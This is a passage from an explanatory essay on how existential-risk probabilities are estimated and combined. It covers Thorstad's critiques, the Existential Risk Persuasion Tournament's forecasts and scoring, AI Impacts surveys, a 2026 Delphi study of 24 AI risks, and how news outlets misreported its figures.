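The defenders have a stronger reply, based on how averages work. A sceptic who gives the one-century version only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a one-in-six risk per century for ever, gets a mean lifetime of about 8,900 years, nearly all of it from the 1%. To bring the mean close to 600 years, the sceptic would have to be almost certain that the hypothesis is false. Thorstad answers that assigning a probability to a model is not an argument for it. The 1% needs support too, and a result that depends so heavily on it is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing it. The mean is also a poor guide to what will probably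 happen, because the median in this example is still less than 400 years.

### Per-century risk and cumulative risk

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations of this kind often confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all periods. In a blog version, Thorstad begins with Nick Bostrom's estimate that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10^16 human lives. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, is worth at least 100 million lives.

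The multiplication is correct, but there will be 10^16 lives only if about a billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. The 10^−8 must therefore be an increase in the chance of surviving all ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in each century, it has to be below about two in a million for that chance to reach even 10^−8. Ord's estimate of the risk this century is about 90,000 times as high.

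A reader may well think the claim is about a tiny reduction in this century's risk, which is far easier to achieve. With a billion people per century and a constant one-in-six risk each century, the expected future is six centuries, or six billion people, so a reduction of 10^−8 in this century's risk is worth about 60 lives.

Thorstad names two further mistakes: ignoring background risk and neglecting population dynamics. Ignoring background risk means treating one danger as if it were the only one. Even if a project prevents one kind of catastrophe, the others still limit how long humanity can expect to survive.

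One answer to the cumulative-risk objection is that people today don't have to make every century safe themselves. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting a billion. Raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01% adds 10^−8 to the chance of surviving the whole billion years. The argument is valid, and 0.01 percentage points is a modest improvement. But the 1-in-10,000 chance is a strong claim, because it requires some real possibility that the risk falls almost to zero and stays there. Some critics add that "mistake" is the wrong word for disputed assumptions about the future. That seems fair for the time of perils, but confusing a per-century reduction with a cumulative one is an error whatever one assumes about the future.

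### Would faster growth shorten the danger?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies choose to spend more on safety, which could explain the fall in risk. The model also bears on whether the world should slow technological progress. They argue that faster progress may raise the yearly hazard for a while but still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology.

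Suppose the world must pass through a stage of technology that lasts 100 years and carries a hazard of 0.2% a year, with no risk afterwards. The accumulated hazard is 0.2, so the chance of catastrophe is 18%. If progress is twice as fast and the yearly hazard is unchanged, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 9.5%. If progress stops during the stage, the hazard continues forever and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

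The benefit disappears if the danger comes from each new invention rather than from the time spent living with it. Doubling the speed then doubles the yearly hazard to 0.4%, and the total risk is 18% again. If haste also makes people careless and the hazard triples to 0.6%, the total rises to 26%. Faster growth therefore helps most with state risks, such as existing arsenals, and may make transition risks worse. Many researchers see the arrival of superhuman AI as a transition risk.

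The model also relies on safety measures working well enough. Thorstad said that an earlier version, by Aschenbrenner alone, gives a reason for risk to fall exponentially as safety research grows, but assumes that it falls fast enough. If it falls too slowly, humanity does not survive in the long run. Growth could also spread dangerous tools faster than governments can agree on protection, since no country receives the full benefit of making the world safer.

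### The paradox of doom

If extinction risk is a reason to discount the future, then believing in a higher risk should make people less patient. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that this weakens the incentive to prevent extinction. In their model, each person faces a yearly chance of death, m, and humanity faces a yearly chance of extinction, M. A purely selfish person multiplies next year's welfare by the chance of being alive to enjoy it:

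(1 − M)(1 − m)

Such a person has no reason to care whether they alone die or everyone does. But someone who values a whole family line also counts the people who will be born. With a birth rate of b, the weight becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). Births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so in a population of constant size, where births exactly replace deaths, the weight reduces to 1 − M, which is Stern's discount factor.

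If such a family believes that M is 0.1% a year and then learns that it is 1%, a benefit that arrives in 50 years falls from 95% of its full value to 61%. A sea wall or a long research programme now looks less worthwhile, and if the family cancels a project that would have made the world safer, the danger grows. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes, and they recommend binding international agreements to counteract it.

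They allow one exception, for an intervention that people believe will lower the extinction risk. The exception is very large, because lowering the risk is the purpose of prevention. The paradox applies most clearly to projects with some other benefit that arrives late.

Even for prevention, a higher starting risk can make the same reduction less valuable. A permanent cut of 0.05 percentage points in the yearly risk doubles the mean lifetime from 1,000 years to 2,000 if the risk starts at 0.1%. If it starts at 1%, the same cut adds only about five years, because the remaining danger is so large. The result reverses if the danger is confined to one century and a million safe years follow. Eliminating a one-in-six risk then adds about 167,000 years, while eliminating a 1% risk adds 10,000, so a person who learns that the danger is greater has more reason to act.

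The paradox is a theoretical result and may have little effect on real behaviour. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. Compared with that rate, the effect of an increase in extinction risk from 0.1% to 1% a year would be hard to detect. It would matter more to a government that followed Stern and discounted welfare only for the risk of extinction.

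## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: how forecasters' numbers are obtained

Stern's 0.1% was an assumption, and Ord's one in six was one philosopher's judgement. Other probabilities come from groups of forecasters, who estimate the chance of a catastrophe over a span of years. Someone else may later convert that estimate into a yearly rate. The largest such exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

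Participants stopped updating the tournament's AI figures on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figures are out of date. They are still useful for studying method because participants gave probabilities for three dates, which show how they thought the risk was spread over time.

### Stages and rewards

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, called for people who had studied existential risk and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The organisers offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants forecast alone in the first of four stages, then worked in teams, where they argued and revised their numbers. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones.

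The tournament mostly failed to persuade its participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their own views, on questions where the results were unlikely to embarrass them.

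Rewarding accuracy is also difficult when the question is about extinction. Nobody would be left to reward for predicting it correctly, and forecasters who correctly predict survival to 2100 can't be rewarded until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly, partly because feedback is so slow. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions were closest to the others' answers scored highest.

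The hope is that people who predict their peers well also predict events well. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, in a post on the tournament's AI results, mention some evidence that the two skills go together on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether they also do on questions that run to 2100. This matters because the best scorers gave much lower risks. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among the top fifth of scorers was 0.24%. For superforecasters, the two figures were 0.38% and 0.088%.

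There are two reasons not to rely on the lower figures. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Also, superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may partly reflect how well they know their colleagues.

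Predictions of other people's answers can also be mistaken for probabilities. In its newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* presented as a 23% chance. But someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose a description should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the wording. This question was about the speed of progress, but the same mistake in a question about catastrophe would make the resulting hazard rate wrong.

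### What counted as a catastrophe

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. If an AI took permanent control of the world but left nearly everyone alive, that would meet neither definition, though many people would call it an existential catastrophe.

The 5,000 threshold affected the teams' arguments. Several reasoned that an AI would have little to gain from hunting down isolated groups, and one pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. These points are a reason to doubt that AI would kill nearly everyone, but they have no bearing on whether humans would stay in charge. The forecasters' extinction figures are therefore probably lower than their p(doom), the probability they would give to AI causing an existential catastrophe of any kind.

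The choice of threshold changes which danger looks greater. The median superforecaster gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance and an AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance. For extinction, AI ranked higher, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear war.

### Rebuilding the hazard from three dates

For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median expert gave 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. These are cumulative probabilities, so each one includes the one before. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities at two dates n years apart, the chance of getting through the years between them, given survival to the first date, is (1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁). The annual probability in that period is

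p = 1 − [(1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁)]^(1/n)

For 2030 to 2050, the fraction is 0.95/0.9965, or 0.953. Its twentieth root is 0.9976, so the annual probability is 0.24%. The table applies the same formula to several of the tournament's medians, counting eight years to 2030.

| Median forecast from 2022 | To 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 | Total to 2100 spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, experts | 0.044% a year | 0.24% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
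| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% | 0.028% |
| AI extinction, experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% | 0.039% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% | 0.005% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% | 0.052% |

Spreading the experts' 12% evenly over the years gives a 1.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, almost four times the experts' own forecast for that date. For superforecasters, the same method gives 0.22% by 2030, which is 22 times their forecast. The error is much smaller by 2050, when the method gives 4.5% for the experts instead of their 5%. The constant-hazard assumption is therefore least accurate in the first few years, which are the years people usually have in mind when they hear a yearly rate.

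Spreading the risk evenly over the years distorts the nuclear forecast much less, giving 0.42% by 2030 compared with the stated 0.50%. The yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe hardly changes until 2050, as one would expect of a state risk from arsenals that already exist. The AI hazard starts close to zero and then jumps, because participants were forecasting a danger from machines that nobody had yet built.

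The forecasts for after 2050 are harder to interpret. The AI catastrophe hazard falls in both groups, which would fit a transition whose outcome for humanity is settled by then. But the superforecasters' extinction hazard rises nearly fivefold. Taken literally, their figures imply that about one in 25 AI catastrophes between 2030 and 2050 would end in extinction, and about one in four after that. Superforecasters may have expected later systems to be far more capable, or the pattern may be an accident of combining medians.

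As with Ord's estimate, any expected lifetime depends on the risk after the forecast ends. If the yearly risk implied by the experts' forecast stayed at 0.15% after 2100, the median wait for an AI catastrophe, counted from 2022, would be about 450 years. If the risk fell to zero after 2100, there would be an 88% chance that an AI catastrophe never happens.

The economist Matt Clancy made a similar conversion in a paper on whether scientific progress is worth its risks. He used the tournament's forecasts about engineered pandemics to set the yearly danger in a "time of perils" that begins only when biology has advanced far enough. The yearly rate depends on when that period starts. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100. Spread over all 78 years, that is about 0.00013% a year. If the danger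 begins only in 2080, the same total falls within 20 years and the rate is 0.0005% a year. In a model that continues beyond 2100, the later start would therefore make the years after 2100 more dangerous, though the forecast is the same.

### Medians that belong to nobody

The rebuilt curves have a deeper weakness because the institute took a separate median for each date, and the forecaster who gave the median answer for 2030 may not be the one who gave it for 2050. An example with three invented forecasters shows what can happen.

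| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly risk, 2030 to 2050 | Yearly risk, 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 5% | 6% | 0.21% | 0.02% |
| Ben | 0.1% | 1% | 20% | 0.05% | 0.43% |
| Cleo | 0.35% | 8% | 12% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Median for each date | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

The bottom row matches the real experts' medians exactly, but none of the three forecasters holds that view. Ana and Cleo think the danger falls steeply after 2050, Ben thinks it rises ninefold, and the medians suggest a mild decline. It is better to work out each person's survival curve and then average the curves, as with Hellman's possible rates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes a version of this for forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst fits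 a curve to each response and then combines the curves, using judgement in both steps.

A few very high answers can dominate an average. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, but one superforecaster's opening answer was 21.9%. Among 88 people, that answer alone would put the mean at about 0.25%, or 2,500 times the median. For extinction from AI by 2100, the middle 90% of all participants' answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding answers of exactly zero.

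Some individual curves may have been inconsistent. One participant complained afterwards of seeing people give a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. This would require a negative hazard, since an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

When opinions differ this much, few people may hold views near the median. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to its summary of that project, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. If the yearly risk is constant, these are about 0.29% and 0.0016% a year, or mean lifetimes of roughly 350 and 64,000 years.

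### Percentages, odds and time limits

The wording of a question can change the answer even more. The institute also surveyed 912 US college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of other probabilities, from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median for extinction was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

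As yearly rates, the two extinction answers are about 0.07% and 1 in 1.2 billion, which give humanity a mean lifetime of 1,500 years or 1.2 billion years. The second answer is too low to be credible, because it puts the risk from all causes below the one in a billion a year that Kent's critics attributed to asteroids alone. That doesn't make the 5% right, since people who think of extinction as "possible but unlikely" may simply pick whatever number sounds unlikely in the format they are given. The format and the examples changed together, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

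Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed, because many experts have thought about these numbers before and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities. The tournament did not test this. Its background notes on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, so participants had an anchor too.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, replied to this worry in its *FAQ*. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought most about the subject also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. These are fair points against the idea that researchers write 5% when they mean a tiny number, but only an experiment on researchers could show how much the format affects their answers.

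AI Impacts has tested the effect of a time limit. In 2023 it asked researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly gave each of them one of three versions:

- caused by future AI advances, with no date: median 5%
- caused by humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems, with no date: median 10%
- caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years: median 5%

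The first two medians are in the wrong order. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Describing a specific danger seems to have made it more believable.

The first and third medians are consistent only if nearly all the danger falls within the next century. A respondent who sees AI as a transition risk that will be over by 2123 could well think that. But different people answered the two versions, and many people prefer round numbers, so the equal medians may also mean that researchers say about 5% whatever the time limit. A 5% chance in a century is 0.05% a year, but if the same researchers would also say 5% for the next decade, the rate would be 0.5% a year. The undated version can't be converted to a constant yearly rate, because at any constant rate above zero the event would eventually be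 certain.

Many researchers are also more worried than the median suggests. Between 41% and 51% put the chance above 10%, depending on the wording, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but had not released the results when it published its answers to critics.

### Who answers

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, or about 15%, took part. In principle this leaves a lot of room for error. The respondents who said 5% or more make up only about 7.5% of everyone contacted, and the survey contains no direct evidence about the views of the 85% who didn't take part.

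Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites several critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them reflected the perspective of people who fear doom. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspected that busy senior people often do the same, which would leave a more junior sample. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

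AI Impacts had tried to prevent this kind of bias by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, paying respondents, and sending many reminders. The best evidence against the bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Concern about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, and their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Other known biases partly offset each other. Women were less likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, while people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher risks. Worried researchers are therefore unlikely to have caused the 5% median, but this evidence doesn't address Dietterich's other complaint that most respondents probably did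 no careful analysis before answering.

Selection is a bigger problem for the tournament, which required months of work from each participant. The organisers advertised on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has many members who worry about AI. In comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers quoted the report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore partly reflect who was willing to join and stay, rather than a difference between specialists and generalists.

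Choosing forecasters by their record doesn't settle the probability either. In 2022 Samotsvety, a team with an unusually good record, put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%. A takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity, so this isn't directly comparable with the tournament superforecasters' 2.13%, but the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

People who choose to hear about the danger can be even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard gave a median probability of existential risk from AI of 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards. The question was conditional on companies developing advanced AI unimpeded, which would raise the answers somewhat, but even the median before the event was ten times the researchers' median.

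### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute compared these answers with the forecasts, and it described the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

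| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

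If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are far from independent and count as closer to one surprise than four.

The participants did not underrate technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. They did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of the whole group was considerably more accurate than a typical individual, which is the best argument for using medians despite their faults.

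The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

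Forecasters who underrate AI progress do not necessarily underrate its danger, but superforecasters' estimates of the two were linked. In a survey after the tournament, their median chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 was 13%, with the term defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Those who answered the survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if such AI arrives by 2070. If one person held all these median views and raised the 13% to 90% without changing their conditional beliefs, their estimate of the extinction risk would rise to about 0.9%, four times the original figure.

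Faster progress also moves the danger forward in time. Suppose the experts' more dangerous period, at 0.24% a year, had started at the end of 2025 instead of 2030, and the later rate of 0.15% had also started five years early. The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would rise from 0.35% to 1.3%, but the probability by 2100 would rise only from 12% to 12.5%. A forecaster who misjudged the timing by five years could therefore be almost right about the risk by 2100 and still be wrong by a factor of about four about the risk by 2030.

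## The 2026 Delphi study of 24 AI risks: combining risks that are not independent

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament treated AI as a single source of catastrophe. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech have since divided the danger from AI into 24 risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each risk might do within five years. Getting a single probability of catastrophe or a waiting time from their study requires combining the estimates for all 24 risks. The result depends mostly on how the risks are related, and the researchers did not ask the experts about that.

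### The questions and the answers

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This one had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The points an expert put on "catastrophic" are their estimate of the percentage chance of a catastrophe, and the researchers averaged these estimates across the panel. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy.

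The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies from one another.

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The yearly figures come from the annualising formula and are not in the study.

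| Risk | Chance of catastrophe in five years, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigation | Business as usual, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 4.7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 4.6% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 3.9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 3.6% |
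| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% | 2.7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigation, five stayed above 10%: the top three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

The intervals show how much each average might change with a different selection of experts, not how much the experts disagreed. They disagreed a lot about catastrophes. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the experts had seen one another's answers, so their opinions were no longer independent. Each expert rated only familiar subjects, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues add that their panel consisted of risk specialists, not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey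 may be more worried than their peers.

### How high or low the total could be

For two risks, A and B, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction is needed because the sum double-counts cases where both happen. For dangerous capabilities and weapons, the sum is 42.5%. If the two never happen in the same five years, the chance of at least one is also 42.5%. If they are independent, the chance of both is 4.5%, so the chance of at least one is 38%. If every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 21.5%.

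The same reasoning gives limits for any number of risks:

largest single probability ≤ chance of at least one ≤ sum of the probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is higher)

These limits hold however the risks are related, but they can be very far apart. For the five risks in the table, they are 21.5% and 89.9%. For all 24, the upper limit is 100%, because 18 risks of 10% already add up to 180%.

Suppose the 18 risks are independent and each has exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years. The chance of escaping all of them is 0.9^18, or 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%. That is about 32% a year, with a mean wait of 2.6 years (one divided by the hazard rate). Using the higher published figures where they exist, and 5% for the other six risks, raises the five-year chance to 94%.

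At the other extreme, the risks can only occur together, and their combined probability is the largest single figure, 21.5%. That is 4.7% a year, or a mean wait of about 21 years. The same expert answers can therefore give a mean wait of under three years or about 21 years.

Most of the links that the experts described would make the risks tend to occur together, which makes the total lower than if they were independent. The total would be higher than under independence if one catastrophe made the others less likely, for example by frightening governments into imposing strict controls.

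### Shared causes

Competitive dynamics are the clearest example of a shared cause. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, told Burnham that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" because it tempts companies and countries to move fast and neglect safety (*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

Suppose there is a 25% chance that an AI race gets out of hand, and that each of the 18 risks has a 34% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The average for each risk is still 10%. At least one catastrophe is almost certain if the race gets out of hand, and the chance is 30% if it doesn't. The overall chance is therefore 48%, which gives a naive mean wait of 7.7 years. If the risks were independent, the chance would be 85%.

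A shared cause doesn't reduce the expected number of catastrophes. Eighteen risks of 10% give an average of 1.8 catastrophes, whether or not the risks are related. But a shared cause concentrates the catastrophes in fewer five-year periods, so the world is more likely to have none, and more likely to have several if it has any. In this example, a period with at least one catastrophe has 3.8 on average, compared with 2.1 if the risks were independent.

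Disagreement among experts has a similar effect on the total. Suppose half the panel gives every risk 1% and the other half gives every risk 19%, so the average is again 10%. Even if every expert thinks the risks are independent, the optimists' total is 17% and the pessimists' is 98%, which average 57%. It is better to combine the risks within each expert's view and then average the totals, for the same reason that someone unsure of the yearly rate of nuclear war should average survival curves. That would be difficult in this study because most experts rated only some of the risks.

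### Overlapping categories and chain reactions

Some of the 24 risks overlap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists weapons development and cyber-offence under dangerous capabilities, and has another category for people who use AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both, so a single attack that killed two million people with such a weapon would count as a catastrophe in two categories. Power centralisation includes growing inequality, which also has its own category.

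Saeri and colleagues chose this list partly because its creators had designed the categories to be mutually exclusive, but the experts' comments show that the categories were hard to separate. The study's supplement uses the same remark about AI hacking tools to illustrate three risks: security flaws in AI systems, cyberattacks and fraud.

The experts also handled causes and effects differently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance because other categories already covered its effects. The published averages therefore count some catastrophes under both the cause and the effect, and others only once. No single correction can remove the double counting, since nobody knows how often it happened.

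One disaster can also cause another. Suppose two risks each have a 10% chance, and when the first happens, it causes the second in half of cases. The chance of both is then 5%, compared with 1% if they were independent, and the chance of at least one is 15% instead of 19%. A disaster caused by an earlier one adds to the damage, but not to the chance that at least one disaster happens. This calculation assumes that the 10% for the second risk already includes the cases caused by the first. An expert who considered each risk separately may have left those cases out, which would make the 10% too low.

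### The warning and the press coverage

Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that the 18 figures do not imply a high probability of at least one catastrophe. They did not ask about that probability and think the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), states more prominently that the probabilities "should not be aggregated into a single overall figure" because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

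This is a good reason not to quote 180% or 85%, but anyone who accepts all of the panel's averages must still put the total at 21.5% or more. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), co-author Michael Noetel put the overall chance at "at least a 10 per cent". That is correct, but the study's numbers support a minimum more than twice as high.

The more common mistake in the four news reports considered here was to present the figure for one category as the risk from AI as a whole. None of the journalists added the figures together.

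Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* listed the five main risks separately. But its opening sentence gave a one in five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm that "could kill millions". This joins two categories with "or", so one in five is right only if they overlap almost completely. The study also counts a large enough financial loss as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies. Axios added that the chances stayed above 10% with mitigation, which is wrong for competitive dynamics and false information. It did not mention the warning against combining the figures.

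International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), which drew on Axios, made the mistakes worse. It opened with a 20% chance that AI would do something catastrophic, treating the probability for one category as if it covered them all. Its headline said that one in five scientists believed AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which turns an average probability into a share of people. By coincidence, 21.6% of the experts named dangerous capabilities among their three greatest concerns, but in answer to a different question.

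In Ukraine, InternetUA's *Як розвиток технологій може вбити людство* (2026) put the chance of an "AI apocalypse" at 10% now, rising above 20% if nobody regulates AI. These appear to be the two figures for dangerous capabilities, mislabelled. The higher one is the estimate if current practices continue, and the lower one is the estimate with new safeguards. In Australia, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* kept the 24 risks separate but also left out the warning.

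### When one bad year makes the next one worse

Years can depend on each other just as risks can. Compounding yearly chances works only if each one is conditional on what happened in earlier years, and a long-run average is not.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% in a year that follows a quiet one, but 30% in a year that follows a catastrophe, because institutions are still weak. In the long run, one year in 15 (6.7%) has a catastrophe. Compounding that average gives a 29% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, but the true chance is 23% after a quiet year and 43% after a catastrophic one. The mean wait for the next catastrophe is 20 years in the first case and 15 in the second.

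Clustering also makes consecutive disasters more common. In this example, 2% of pairs of neighbouring years have a catastrophe in both, compared with 0.4% if the years were independent. This matters most when recovery is slow. Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* cites ecology research finding that populations are generally more likely to go extinct when bad years come in runs, because the bad conditions can last longer than the population needs to recover.

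A disaster could instead make the following years safer, if it led governments to adopt controls they had resisted. Sandberg notes that human responses can have long-lasting effects in both directions. An ordinary survival curve averages over these possible histories, so it can hide the chance of a long run of bad years.

### Why "lifetime" is the wrong word

Most of the catastrophes in this study could happen more than once, so the 21 years is a return period (the average time between catastrophes), not the time humanity has left. At a constant 4.7% a year, the world would have nearly five catastrophes per century on average. Both figures depend on a five-year forecast holding for decades.

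The threshold of $100 billion in losses is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output, which is more than $100 trillion. One expert calculated that losses would reach the threshold if a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, were out of work for a year, and pointed out that this could happen even in a future where AI benefits society overall.

The threshold is also easier to reach than it looks because only one kind of harm has to be catastrophic. The scale covers ten kinds, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. According to MIT FutureTech's notes on the results, experts who thought an event could cause several kinds of harm had to rate it by the most severe one. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would therefore be catastrophic even if it killed nobody.

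Some experts thought AI had already passed the threshold. In two comments, one on cyberattacks and one on scams, experts put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. On that reading, a catastrophe can be a steady loss that builds up with no particular date, like the cost of ordinary crime, so a waiting time for it has no clear meaning. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. If some experts counted all of it, their probabilities include losses that AI did not cause.

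Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several other problems with the scale:

- They raised the lower limit for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, but left the upper limit for a "severe" loss at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion therefore fits neither level.
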